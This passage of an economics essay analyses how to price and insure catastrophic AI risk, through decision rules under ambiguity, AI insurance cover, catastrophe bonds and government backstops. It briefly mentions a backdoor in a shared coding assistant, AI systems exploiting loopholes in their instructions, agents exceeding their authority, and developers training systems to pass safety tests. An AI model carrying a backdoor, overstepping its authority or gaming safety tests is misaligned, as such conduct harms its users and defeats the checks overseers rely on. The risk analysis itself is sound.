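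Under minimax regret, which Savage proposed in 1951, the developer picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. An option's regret is the gap between its value and the value of the best option under the same probability. If p is 1 in 100,000, restricting access has a regret of $0.192 billion. If p is 1 in 1,000, open release is worth $0.699 billion less than restriction. The developer therefore again chooses restriction.

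*Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) warns that people sometimes confuse minimax regret with maxmin, although the two agree only in special cases. If vetting customers were impossible, for example, maxmin would favour withholding, because its worst case is zero, compared with −$0.31 billion for open release. Minimax regret would favour open release, because its largest regret is $0.31 billion, compared with $0.68 billion for withholding.

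Both calculations compare average results under different probabilities. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, describes this as a hybrid of averaging and worst-case reasoning. A release followed by a catastrophe costs about $1,000 billion, while withholding before a quiet year forgoes at most $0.8 billion, so if the rules compared single outcomes instead, both would favour withholding even if the chance of catastrophe were 1 in a trillion.

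### Searching for a robust choice

Robust decision making tests options against many possible futures to find one that performs acceptably in most of them and to learn when it fails. Climate economists use it when they cannot agree on a model. *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions* (2026) assembles 100 model structures from published work, derives candidate policies from them, tests each policy across the possible futures and ranks the policies by their largest regret. It averages over uncertain numbers within each model but does not assign probabilities to the models.

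The developer could do the same on a small scale. Suppose the catastrophe has a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000, 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 1,000, and costs $100 billion, $1,000 billion or $3,000 billion. Suppose vetting cuts the probabilities to a tenth or to a half. These assumptions combine into 18 futures. Open release has a negative net value in four of them, and restricted access does in two.

Yet minimax regret now favours withholding. In the future with the highest probability, the largest loss and weak vetting, restricted access loses $1.055 billion a year, while the largest regret from withholding is $0.689 billion. If the developer could show that vetting cuts the probabilities to a tenth, the largest regret from restriction would fall to $0.2 billion, and minimax regret would favour restriction again. The choice therefore depends on how well vetting works, which people can investigate.

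### The break-even probability

Dominitz and Manski (2026), in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*, consider a similar choice, in which a doctor must choose between surveillance and aggressive treatment without knowing whether a patient is ill. On their scale, a healthy patient under surveillance scores 1 and an ill one scores 0. Treatment neutralises the disease but has side effects, so a treated patient scores U, whether ill or healthy. Surveillance has an expected score of 1 − p, where p is the probability of illness, so treatment is better when p is above 1 − U. If U is 0.9, the break-even probability is 10%, so two doctors who put the probability of illness at 20% and 60% can agree to treat.

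For the deployment, the developer sets the values of open and restricted release equal:

0.69 − 1,000p = 0.489 − 100p

0.201 = 900p

p = 0.000223, or about 1 in 4,500

Leaving the catastrophe aside, open release is worth $0.201 billion a year more than restriction. But it increases society's expected loss by $900 billion times the annual probability of the catastrophe, so it has the higher expected value only if that probability is below about 1 in 4,500. Restriction is best from there up to about 1 in 204, and withholding is best above that.

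This threshold is often easier to debate than a point estimate. It comes from the benefits, the losses and the effect of vetting, so people can check it without claiming to know the probability of a catastrophe. They then need to decide only whether that probability is above or below the threshold. Someone who puts it at 1 in 50,000 and someone who puts it at 1 in 6,000 disagree by a factor of eight, but both should favour open release, so they don't need to settle the exact figure.

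The threshold depends on its inputs. If the average catastrophe cost $3,000 billion, as it would with a tail index of 1.5, the threshold would fall to about 1 in 13,400. If vetting only halved the probabilities, it would rise to about 1 in 2,000. Because the analysts' range extends on both sides of 1 in 4,500, someone who finds the whole range credible cannot use this calculation to decide.

### How the rules can go wrong

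A best guess is easy to use, but it can hide how little people agree. If ten experts all say 1 in 10,000, their average is almost the same as that of a panel in which nine say 1 in 100,000 and the tenth says 1 in 1,100. The best guess also depends on the averaging rule. The arithmetic mean of the two ends of the analysts' range is about 1 in 2,000, which favours restriction, while the geometric mean is 1 in 10,000, which favours open release.

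The maxmin choice depends only on the worst probability that the developer includes in the set, so the lower end of the range has no influence. If a critic persuaded the developer to extend the upper end to 1 in 200, the lowest value of restricted access would be −$0.011 billion, and the developer would withhold the system. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025) describes maxmin as often too conservative and minimax regret as less so. Minimax regret is less conservative here, since it would favour restricted access until the upper end reached about 1 in 86.

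Gilboa and Marinacci grant that the maxmin rule looks "almost paranoid" if the set contains every probability consistent with the evidence. They point out that the set can instead depend on a person's caution as well as their knowledge, so a bolder person would use a smaller one. This makes the rule less extreme, but an outsider then cannot tell whether a developer left a probability of 1 in 200 out of the set because of evidence or because of a taste for risk.

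Savage also complained that maxmin can lead people to ignore evidence. Manski confirms this for medical trials, where someone following the rule disregards the results whatever they are. A developer using maxmin could similarly ignore reassuring tests that made a probability of 1 in 1,000 less likely but did not rule it out. Minimax regret often makes sensible use of trial data, though Sadler (2015), in *Minimax and the value of information*, reports Parmigiani's claim that it has the same flaw.

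Dominitz and Manski propose admitting possibilities by degree. Each possibility gets a number from 0 to 1, called its degree of membership, and these numbers need not add up to 1 as probabilities must. The developer multiplies each regret by the corresponding number. If a critic suggests a probability of 1 in 50 and the developer gives it a membership of 1, the largest regret from restriction rises to $1.511 billion, and withholding becomes the better choice. With a membership of 0.1, that regret counts as $0.151 billion, and restriction is the better choice. The method avoids a sharp line between possible and impossible, but someone still has to defend the 0.1. It suits regret better than maxmin, because under maxmin, multiplying a good result by a small number can make it look like the worst case.

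The smooth rule needs even more judgment. The 90% and 10% weights in the example are probabilities of probabilities, which are no easier to justify than a single best guess. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, give the rule a firmer foundation and study the special case in which the decision-maker believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. That belief is reasonable for repeated cyberattacks but hard to justify for a catastrophe that may happen only once.

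Minimax regret has a different weakness, which is that adding an option can change the choice even when that option is rejected. Suppose the developer could also publish the system without safeguards, which doubles the benefits of open release to $1.6 billion but triples the probabilities. This option is worth $1.24 billion at the low end of the range and −$1.73 billion at the high end, and its largest regret of $2.119 billion rules it out. But adding it raises the largest regret from restriction to $0.752 billion, while the largest regret from open release stays at $0.699 billion, so minimax regret now favors open release.

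The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954 and considered it very serious. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) notes that regret theory is still important, partly because it explains some of the choices people actually make. Manski replies that consistency between different lists of options has no value in itself. He argues that how well people fare is what matters, and that the rule need never lead them to an option worse than another in some cases and better in none. This defence is fair for a doctor with a fixed list of treatments, but weaker for a developer that writes its own list, since adding an extravagant option could make open release look moderate.

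### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

All these rules can fail when someone describes a large enough disaster. Suppose a critic says that open release has a 1-in-a-billion yearly chance of destroying a future worth a billion billion dollars. The expected loss is $1 billion a year, more than all the benefits of open release. If the critic makes the future ten times more valuable, a probability of 1 in 10 billion gives the same expected loss. The dismal theorem describes the limiting case, in which the amount worth paying to avoid the disaster has no bound.

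One response is to accept the conclusion. This keeps expected utility intact and treats every additional life as equally important, however many are already at stake, but it can let the least supported numbers in the analysis determine the decision. In *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, Frank (2017) is sympathetic to Weitzman's concern about catastrophes but still calls unlimited willingness to pay an absurd result.

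Another option is to put an upper bound on how bad an outcome can be. If the bound is $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, the critic's scenario contributes at most $100,000 a year. But under that bound, the end of civilisation would count as no worse than losing a year's output. Frank asks whether people's everyday choices about small risks can justify a bound like Weitzman's, and whether a civilisation is worth only the sum of the lives in it.

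Catastrophes can still matter to an estimate when losses are bounded. Frank describes a climate study by Dietz that ruled out losses above 99% of consumption. With greenhouse gases held at 550 parts per million, the study put the average damage from a ton of carbon dioxide at $378 in one case, with a range from $27 to $1,741. A US government estimate from the same climate model was about $43, partly because it used a higher discount rate, which gives less weight to future harm.

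A decision-maker could also ignore probabilities below some cutoff. People do this in daily life, and it answers the critic immediately. But if the cutoff were 1 in 50,000, a thousand developers could each ignore a yearly risk of 1 in 100,000 and together create about a 1% chance of catastrophe each year. Analysts could also get any scenario under the cutoff by splitting it into enough variants. The cutoff therefore has to apply to the combined risk from similar decisions, and even then the evidence doesn't determine where to set it.

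Bounding the loss seems the least bad of these responses, because people can debate the bound openly and see how much it changes the result. The invented deployment does not depend on any of these responses, because its catastrophe has a finite cost and even the lowest probability in the analysts' range is far above those that cause the paradox.

### Precaution

Precautionary principles are rules for acting against serious threats before anyone can prove how likely they are. Frank describes a careful version, which calls for cost-effective steps against plausible catastrophes even when nobody knows their probabilities. A cruder version would forbid almost everything, because almost anything might cause a catastrophe.

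The best argument for caution concerns harms missing from the analysis. Dominitz and Manski's *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) notes that decision theory deals with "known unknowns", meaning possibilities that someone has listed. It cites Grant and Quiggin's case of a regulator choosing between a well-understood option and one whose results depend heavily on unlisted possibilities. If most surprises are unpleasant, an analysis of only the listed risks will make the less understood option look better than it is. Even a regulator who isn't unusually afraid of losses should then lean towards the well-understood option.

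Dominitz and Manski make this precise by setting limits on how much worse the surprises could be under one option than another. With a prior of 1 in 10,000, open release beats restriction by $0.111 billion a year. If unlisted harms would cost society at least that much more under open release, after allowing for how seriously the developer takes them, restriction is the better choice. That is a modest allowance, since the invented deployment has no line for "other" scenarios, and it is about the size of the expected loss from the multi-firm cyber event.

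In an argument about honesty, Frank also points out that economic models of climate change often estimate the damage from extreme warming by extending a curve fitted to small temperature changes. An adviser who leaves out the possibility of collapse because it is hard to quantify has in effect treated it as negligible, and the public suffers if that is wrong.

But withholding a system can have unpleasant surprises too. The system cannot help defenders repair software or researchers develop a vaccine, and customers may turn to a less careful rival. If withholding raised the yearly chance of a trillion-dollar epidemic by 1 in 10,000, its expected cost would be $0.1 billion a year, and the zero in the table would be wrong. Uncertainty about both options can also prevent expected value from ranking them. Suppose surprises could make open release anywhere from $0.05 billion a year better than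 restriction to $0.3 billion worse. Open release's $0.111 billion advantage could then grow, shrink or become a disadvantage, so expected value would no longer show which option is better.

The choice therefore depends heavily on the requirement that precautions be cost-effective. On the listed risks, moving from restricted access to withholding would give up $0.5 billion a year in benefits to avoid an expected loss of at most $0.111 billion. If vetting only halved the probabilities, the loss avoided could reach $0.555 billion, and the same principle could justify withholding the system.

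## What do insurers and investors charge for AI catastrophe?

A developer can compare its options without settling on a single probability, but an insurer has to quote a price or turn the business away. Insurers now quote prices for ordinary AI losses, but they mostly either refuse to cover the largest losses or cap the payout at a low amount. The clearest figures for what investors might charge come from a proposal, not a sale.

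### From expected loss to premium

Much of the risk load in a premium pays for capital, the money an insurer keeps available in case claims exceed premiums. The insurer's owners could invest that money elsewhere, so they expect a return for putting it at risk.

The insurer in the first section covered up to $1 billion a year in losses from the invented deployment, with an expected payout of about $20 million a year. Suppose it sells the same contract for 100 such deployments, and its owners want an 8% annual return on their capital. If the losses are independent, claims average $2 billion a year and exceed $5.5 billion less than once in 200 years. An insurer that accepts this chance of running out of money needs $3.5 billion of capital on top of its expected claims. That is $35 million per contract, which costs about $3 million a year at an 8% return.

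Now suppose all 100 deployments run on the same model, so the multi-firm cyber event hits either all of them or none. Its probability is still 1% a year, and the expected payout doesn't change. But when the event happens, the insurer owes $100 billion, so each contract needs nearly $1 billion of capital.

| 100 contracts | Expected payout per contract | Yearly cost of capital | Premium before running costs |
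|---|---|---|---|
| Independent losses | $20m | $3m | $23m |
| Shared model | $20m | $78m | $98m |
| Shared model, cyber event priced at 3% | $40m | $77m | $117m |

Correlation between losses more than quadruples the premium, even though the expected harm is no greater. Selling more contracts would not lower the premium, because losses in the worst year would grow as fast as premium income.

The last row adds ambiguity. If the evidence is consistent with any probability from 1% to 3%, a cautious insurer charges for 3%, much as it would under the maxmin rule from the previous section. Competition pushes prices down, because buyers tend to choose the cheapest quote, which often comes from the insurer that has underestimated the risk the most. The market price of a poorly understood risk can therefore be too low as well as too high.

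### Which AI risks insurers can cover

Insurers have long used a checklist to decide whether a risk suits insurance. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, reduce it to six criteria:

1. The loss happens by chance.
2. The insurer can assess its probability and size.
3. Different customers' losses are independent.
4. The largest possible loss has a limit.
5. Buyers can afford a premium that the insurer can accept.
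6. The customer does not cause the loss on purpose or grow careless because of the cover.

They then apply the criteria to several AI risks.

| AI risk | Criteria in doubt | Criteria failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination (confident false output) | None | None |
| Model drift (performance decays as conditions change) | None | None |
| Biased decisions | Assessability, independence, affordability | None |
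| Staff using unapproved AI tools | Chance, assessability, limited loss, affordability | No intent |
| False claims to investors about a firm's AI | Chance, assessability | Affordability, no intent |
| Failure of a model that many firms share | Assessability | Independence, limited loss, affordability |

The first and last rows overlap more than the table shows. A chatbot that invents a refund policy for one shop causes an independent loss, but if an update makes the underlying model hallucinate about refunds everywhere, thousands of shops have the same claim on the same day. Hallucination meets the independence criterion only when its cause affects a single customer.

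In the invented deployment, the contained incident meets most of the criteria, while the multi-firm cyber event doesn't meet the independence criterion. The societal catastrophe meets almost none of the criteria except chance. An insurer can't assess its probability, and a trillion-dollar loss would exceed any private insurer's capital. Holding enough capital to cover the loss in full would cost $80 billion a year at an 8% rate, a hundred times the deployment's yearly benefits. That cost would be the same whether the catastrophe had a probability of 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 100,000.

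An insurer can, however, write a limit into the contract for any risk.

### Capping a loss without a probability

Gen Re describes a hypothetical insurer that collects $150 million a year in premiums but could owe $8 billion if a backdoor in a shared AI coding assistant hit 4,000 of its 10,000 customers. At an 8% annual cost of capital, holding $8 billion against that event would cost $640 million a year, more than four times the insurer's premium income.

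Gen Re's solution is a sub-limit, a lower cap that applies only to certain causes of loss. If the sub-limit for shared software failures is $100,000 per policy, instead of the full $2 million, the insurer can owe at most $400 million for the backdoor across its 4,000 policies. Capital to cover this would cost $32 million a year, which the insurer could probably pay from the $100 million left after $50 million of ordinary claims.

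The calculation uses only the number of customers and the limit, so it holds for any probability of a backdoor. The sub-limit also makes the remaining ambiguity about that probability less important. If the yearly probability were between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 50, the backdoor's expected cost to the insurer would range from $8 million to $160 million without the sub-limit, and from $0.4 million to $8 million with it.

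Insurers buy their own cover from reinsurers, and those contracts also have caps. In a common arrangement called a quota share, the reinsurer takes a fixed share of premiums and losses, but Gen Re notes that the reinsurer often pays no more than about three times the premium it received. If the hypothetical insurer passes on half its business, or $75 million of premiums, the reinsurer would pay at most $225 million. With the sub-limit, claims from the backdoor and a normal year total $450 million, so the reinsurer's half just reaches that cap. Without the sub-limit, claims total $8.05 billion, and the insurer would have to pay more than $7.8 billion itself.

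The sub-limit only works if the contract clearly defines a shared failure. Standard wording for cyber policies counts an event as widespread if its trigger affects a stated number of outside computer systems. The default number in the template is five, but each insurer can change it. The insurer also needs to know which customers depend on which suppliers. If two coding assistants run on the same underlying model, an insurer that lists them separately will underestimate its largest possible loss. Even without such a list, the sub-limit caps the loss from one event at 10,000 × $100,000, or $1 billion.

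But a sub-limit doesn't prevent the backdoor. If each of the 4,000 firms loses $2 million, it receives $100,000 and bears the other $1.9 million. The sub-limit therefore shifts $7.6 billion in losses from the insurer to its customers. Some would go bankrupt and pass their losses on to suppliers, lenders and employees. The insurer can calculate its own risk only because it has left the part it couldn't calculate with customers who may know even less about it.

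Lloyd's of London, a large insurance market, requires stand-alone cyberattack policies to exclude state-backed attacks and to include a reliable way to decide whether a state was responsible.

### Catastrophe bonds

Insurers already pass some extreme risks to investors through catastrophe bonds, mostly for natural disasters. Investors put money into a separate legal entity, which holds it in safe assets as collateral. The company that wants cover pays them a yearly coupon. If the disaster defined in the contract happens, the investors lose some or all of the collateral, which pays for the damage. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends.

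In January 2026, AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposed that AI developers issue such bonds. The proposal assumes an expected loss of 2% of the collateral each year, without deriving that figure from a risk model. It then adds four to six times the expected loss as compensation for risk, which gives a coupon of

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

If each of five large developers paid $10 million a year, their combined $50 million would support about $350 million to $500 million of collateral, at an annual charge of 10% to 14% of the collateral. The expected payout would be $7 million to $10 million a year, so the developers would pay five to seven times their expected recovery, compared with three times in Gen Re's example.

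The proposal calls its factor of four to six a "risk multiple" and compares it with a historical range of about two to five. But investors usually define a bond's multiple as its coupon, not counting the return on the collateral, divided by its expected loss. The difference changes the results:

| Meaning of a multiple of 4 to 6 | Coupon | Coupon ÷ expected loss | Collateral for $50m a year |
|---|---|---|---|
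| Added to the expected loss, as proposed | 10–14% | 5–7 | $357m–$500m |
| Coupon divided by expected loss, as usual | 8–12% | 4–6 | $417m–$625m |

If the historical figures follow the usual definition, the proposed bonds would cost at least as much as the top of the range. That is plausible for a new and poorly understood risk, but the price is further from precedent than it appears in the proposal.

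The 2% expected loss matters much more. If the true figure were 5%, a 12% coupon would be only 2.4 times the expected loss, and investors would probably want more. If it were 0.2%, the coupon would be 60 times the expected loss, and developers would do better to keep the risk themselves. Nobody has the loss record needed to choose between these figures.

The bonds would also be small relative to the losses. Collateral of $500 million would cover 5% of losses from the hypothetical multi-firm cyber event and 0.05% of those from the societal catastrophe. AI Frontiers expects the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years if regulators required cover or investors gained confidence. At $5 billion, it would cover half of the losses from the cyber event.

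### Choosing a trigger

A bond needs a trigger, the condition that releases the money. AI Frontiers compares three kinds. A trigger based on a court award is accurate but slow, so victims could wait years. A parametric trigger relies on a measurable event, such as an AI system gaining access to more than a set amount of resources, and pays quickly. An index trigger pays when AI losses across the whole industry pass a threshold. It avoids arguments over which company was responsible, but careful developers share the cost of a careless developer's failures.

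Parametric triggers work well for hurricanes because wind speed and location predict damage well. Leung and colleagues argue that AI has no equivalent yet, since neither an outage nor the withdrawal of a model closely matches losses. A bond that paid after a 24-hour outage would pay nothing for Gen Re's backdoor, because the coding assistant would keep working. This mismatch between the trigger and the loss is called basis risk. AI Frontiers suggests that a measurable event could move the money into escrow until a court decided whether to release it, which would prevent some wrong payments but bring back the delay.

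To reward safety, AI Frontiers would add a surcharge to each developer's coupon based on an independent index of its safety practices, which would draw on audits and tests of dangerous capabilities. This would partly offset the index trigger's weak incentives for safety, if the scores track risk.

An academic design called the AI risk bond lets the developer choose the trigger. It covers extreme disasters as well as unpredictable behaviour by current AI systems, such as exploiting loopholes in their instructions. Independent auditors rate how harmful a system's effects are likely to be and how much they could vary, and investors use the ratings to decide what return they want. In the design's mathematical model, investors accept a lower return if the average effect improves, and usually also if better disclosure makes the effects less uncertain.

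The model compares a safe investment with a bond whose buyers lose everything if the trigger occurs. A risk-averse investor is indifferent between them when

(1 − p) × (1 − e^(−aR)) = 1 − e^(−ar)

where p is the probability of the trigger, R and r are what a dollar grows to in the bond and the safe investment, and a measures risk aversion. If the safe investment earns 4% and p is 2%, an investor who doesn't mind risk wants a return of about 6%. With a at 2, the investor wants about 12%. Above a p of about 12.5%, that investor refuses the bond at any return. The model exaggerates this effect because its investor puts everything into a single bond, whereas a real fund could buy a small share of many.

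Investors should accept a lower return on a bond with a clear, narrow trigger because they are less likely to lose their money, although the designers expect them to demand a higher return if the trigger is too narrow. Vague wording may well put investors off. In the model, too, the return falls as the disaster needed to trigger the bond becomes more severe. A low return could therefore mean that a system is safe or that the bond almost never pays out. Victims would benefit from a broad trigger but have no part in the sale, so a regulator or standards body would have to set a minimum breadth.

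### What an unsold bond would reveal

AI Frontiers argues that if the bonds failed to sell at plausible prices, this would be useful evidence that an AI catastrophe is more likely than developers or regulators had assumed. Investors sometimes know things that regulators don't, but they could refuse the bonds for other reasons.

Suppose an investor's best estimate of the expected loss is 2%, the figure in the proposal. An AI disaster would probably cause technology shares to fall sharply, as AI Frontiers acknowledges. If the investor would value a dollar twice as much after such a fall, they need a coupon of at least 4% to break even. If they also think the expected loss could be as high as 8%, and insist on a fair return in that case, the coupon has to be 16%. This is above the proposed range, so the bond goes unsold even though the investor agrees with the developers' best estimate. A badly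 written trigger could also leave the bond unsold, because investors might expect years of lawsuits over whether to pay.

AI Frontiers suggests that investors could hedge by betting against technology shares. That would help if the shares fell when the bond paid out, but it would lose money in every year the shares rose.

A failed bond sale might reveal little about the risk. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 20% chance that the risk is much higher than developers say. It sees a 90% chance that the sale will fail if the risk is that high, and a 70% chance if the developers are right, since correlation, ambiguity and doubts about the trigger could still deter investors. After a failed sale, the probability of high risk rises only from 20% to about 24%.

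A successful bond sale could also produce a misleading price, especially for the risk that civilisation ends. Investors who would then be dead or have nothing to buy would lose little extra by losing their collateral, so they might sell cover against that outcome very cheaply.

Differences in coupon between bonds would be more informative. If two developers issued bonds with the same size, length and trigger, many of the reasons to avoid AI bonds would apply equally to both. If one bond paid 14% and the other 10%, that would suggest investors thought the first developer was riskier.

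### The market in late 2026

Much AI cover still comes from policies that do not mention AI, which the industry calls silent cover. For example, a cyber or professional liability policy might pay when an AI agent leaks data or gives bad advice, depending on how a court reads the contract. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) argue that most insurers' exposure to AI agents takes this form, which means nobody has priced it. They also report that three companies' models account for more than 80% of deployments. The unpriced losses could therefore occur at the same time.

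Insurers are excluding AI from some policies and selling separate policies to cover it. Since January 2026, US insurers that use the industry's standard general liability forms have been able to add exclusions for generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley has filed a much broader exclusion for several kinds of liability cover, including policies that protect company directors.

Specialist cover is growing at the same time. The reinsurer Munich Re has backed guarantees of AI performance since 2018. Armilla, a specialist AI insurer, raised its limit to $25 million in January 2026, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers up to $50 million. According to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026), the insurer Cowbell will sell a policy from January 2027 that pays when an AI tool exceeds its authority, acts without required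 approval or produces unsafe output. It can cover money that an agent sends to a fraudster, or usage charges that an agent runs up when it gets stuck in a loop.

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Of the 461 combinations for which they found a public position, 53% were advertised cover, 28% were silent and 20% were exclusions. These percentages count marketing claims rather than money, and the contracts may be narrower than the advertisements. Cover also doesn't closely follow known harm. In a companion study of 3,054 public incidents, deepfake fraud was the most frequent recent threat, but only three products advertised cover for it, while seven advertised it for model drift, which had caused none of the recorded incidents.

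No product in the survey covers an insurer's combined losses when a shared model fails. Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude such failures for now, but think coverage limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if the industry builds shared data and safety standards.

The companies that build the largest models have trouble buying enough insurance. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that OpenAI could not buy as much coverage as it might need for lawsuits over emerging AI risks, and EconoFact notes that some AI companies have considered setting aside investors' money instead. That money can pay for a lawsuit, but the company still bears the risk.

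Anthropic gave a more direct account when it filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October 2026. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from its own technology. Anthropic also warned in the filing that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a severe incident, according to *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (EconoTimes, 2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the company's statement that its existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage".

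Companies have legal reasons to list every serious risk in such a filing, so the warning does not show how likely Anthropic thinks a catastrophe is. It is better evidence about insurance, because the company knows what cover it has. The filing also includes Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement, which insurance did not fully pay for, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. The settlement was at least three times the collateral that AI Frontiers proposes for five developers together. Sellers also reports that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are unlimited promises to cover other parties' losses. These can move risk back to the developer just as insurers are trying to limit it.

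### Can insurers make AI safer?

Insurance can make customers careless because someone else pays for their mistakes, a problem economists call moral hazard. But an insurer also has a reason to prevent claims. It can inspect a customer, require safeguards, make the customer pay part of each loss or refuse to renew the policy. Trout (2025) argues in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that insurance reduces harm when these efforts prevent more harm than the carelessness causes. Trout works for AIUC, which sells AI insurance, though the company did not fund the research.

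An insurer does not need an accurate price to give a developer a reason to vet its customers. Suppose vetting costs $10 million, and the insurer charges $30 million a year, or $15 million if an auditor confirms that the developer vets. The developer saves $5 million by vetting. Vetting would still save money if both premiums were far too low, as long as the gap between them exceeded the cost of vetting. The insurer only has to be right that vetting reduces the risk enough to justify the discount.

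Trout sees the most potential in catastrophes that harm outsiders, because customers and competitors do little to discipline developers over such harm. A developer also can't lose more than it owns. Suppose the developer in the invented deployment has $20 billion in assets and could spend $100 million on a measure that halves a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a trillion-dollar catastrophe. The measure would cut society's expected loss by $500 million a year but the developer's own by only $10 million, so the developer would not willingly pay for it.

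Today's insurance barely changes that. The same measure would save an insurer with a $50 million limit only $25,000 a year in expected claims, so the insurer has almost no financial reason to insist on it. Trout therefore favours a law that would require a few large developers to buy extensive catastrophe cover, ideally from a specialised mutual, an insurer that its customers own. The law would bar developers from relying solely on an insurer they own, which might have little reason to be stricter than they are.

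Extensive cover would require a lot of capital. If the mutual held $100 billion and paid 8% a year for it, the cost would be $8 billion a year, or $1.6 billion for each of five members. It could hold less and collect from its members after a disaster, but they might be unable to pay then. With only five members, it would also spread risk very little. Its main advantages would be that its staff could study a few developers closely and that each member would have a reason to care about the others' safety.

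Sceptics point to cyber insurance, where insurers had similar incentives but often did little to act on them. Trout summarises their evidence that insurers have underpriced risks to win customers, failed to coordinate and sometimes encouraged firms to tick boxes or hide information to avoid liability. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* estimates that the cyber market took about 20 years to mature. Even then, insurers couldn't verify customers' security well enough to discipline them as well as charge them. Semafor reports that cyber insurers suffered massive losses in the 2010s, then adapted by raising premiums, narrowing cover and using more data. Higher premiums and narrower cover protect insurers but don't necessarily prevent attacks.

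This history could repeat faster with AI. Trout and colleagues expect models based on past claims to lag behind AI systems that change every few months, and suggest basing prices on safety test results instead. That would give insurers more recent evidence, but a discount for passing a test also gives developers a reason to train their systems for the test.

Cyber insurance's record is a strong reason not to expect ordinary AI policies to make systems safe. It is a weaker argument against Trout's mandate, because inspecting five developers is easier than inspecting thousands of small firms. But the mandate depends on features the cyber market lacked, especially high coverage limits and inspectors with real access to the systems. CSIS wants the US government to start with a database of AI incidents, modelled on the one in which aviation workers report safety problems. This would help insurers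 price common failures long before it helped them price catastrophes.

### Government backstops

A government can offer more cover than private insurers because it can borrow or raise taxes after a disaster instead of holding capital beforehand. This removes much of the risk load, but the expected loss remains.

Under one possible backstop, private insurers would pay the first $10 billion of losses from an AI disaster. Above that, insurers would pay 20% and the government 80%, up to a total loss of $100 billion. Insurers would pay all losses from the hypothetical $10 billion cyber event. In a $100 billion disaster, they would pay $28 billion and the government $72 billion. In a $1 trillion catastrophe, those payments would be the same, and victims would bear the remaining $900 billion unless the government decided to do more.

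Trout and colleagues argue for planning a backstop before a disaster. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, insurers withdrew terrorism cover, which froze construction projects and grounded aircraft. In Trout and colleagues' worst case, an AI catastrophe with about $100 billion of direct damage could reduce output by several trillion dollars if it set off a slowdown and insurers withdrew in the same way. A backstop already in place could keep cover available while insurers worked out what had happened.

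The drawback of a government backstop is moral hazard, because developers who expect taxpayers to pay for the worst outcomes have less reason to prevent them. Leung and colleagues rate moral hazard as more severe under a backstop than under the other arrangements they compare, and they recommend that insurers and their customers bear part of each loss. They also expect a backstop to be the last of these arrangements to appear, because no AI disaster has yet forced governments to act.

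A government could charge developers for the cover, but like everyone else, it would not know the probability of a catastrophe. For the trillion-dollar catastrophe in the example, the expected cost of the government's $72 billion share is $0.72 million a year if the annual probability is 1 in 100,000, and $72 million if it is 1 in 1,000. Providing the cover for free would subsidize developers by an unknown amount. Taxpayers may already be providing such a subsidy, since a government would find it hard to refuse all help after a catastrophe, even if it had never promised any.

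## How much should a society spend to reduce the risk?

Insurance and government backstops pay for damage after a disaster. A society can also spend money beforehand to make the disaster less likely. If the disaster would kill people, the amount worth spending depends largely on what people would give up for a lower risk of death.

### The value of a statistical life

Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying this year. They would pay $10 million in total, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. It describes how people trade money against small risks, not what anyone would accept to die. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, explain that researchers estimate this value by asking people what they would pay or by studying their choices, such as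 what they spend on bike helmets. US agencies rely mainly on the extra pay that workers get for dangerous jobs.

The US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) now gives the value of a statistical life as $14.2 million for 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. But according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026), the Environmental Protection Agency no longer puts a monetary value on the deaths that its rules on fine particles and ozone prevent, because it considers its past valuations too uncertain.

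For a financial loss, the best amount of insurance equals the amount that gives people the right incentive to prevent the loss. For a death, as Viscusi explains, the amount needed for the right incentive is larger than the best amount of insurance. A parent might buy $1 million of life insurance to replace lost income, yet pay for safety at a rate of $10 million per life, because money is of no use to the dead. Extinction would leave nobody to make a claim, so willingness to pay for prevention can exceed any sum an insurer would cover. At $10 million per life, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than annual US GDP per person. For 330 million Americans, that comes to $33 trillion.

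This stretches the evidence, because people revealed these preferences when facing much smaller risks. Hammitt's *Valuing Mortality Risk in the Time of COVID-19* gives this as one reason the usual value may be too high for a pandemic, but adds that people may pay more to avoid risks that are dreaded, catastrophic or ambiguous. Growiec and Prettner's *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) calculates that a society might give up 70% or more of its yearly consumption to cut an extinction risk from 10% to zero. These sums are the most a society would pay to remove the risk entirely. How much it should spend also depends on how much risk the money removes.

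### Jones's spending rule

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, models a typical person with income y who spends x on reducing the risk and consumes the rest, c = y − x. The probability of extinction, δ(x), falls as x rises. The person wants to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) × βV

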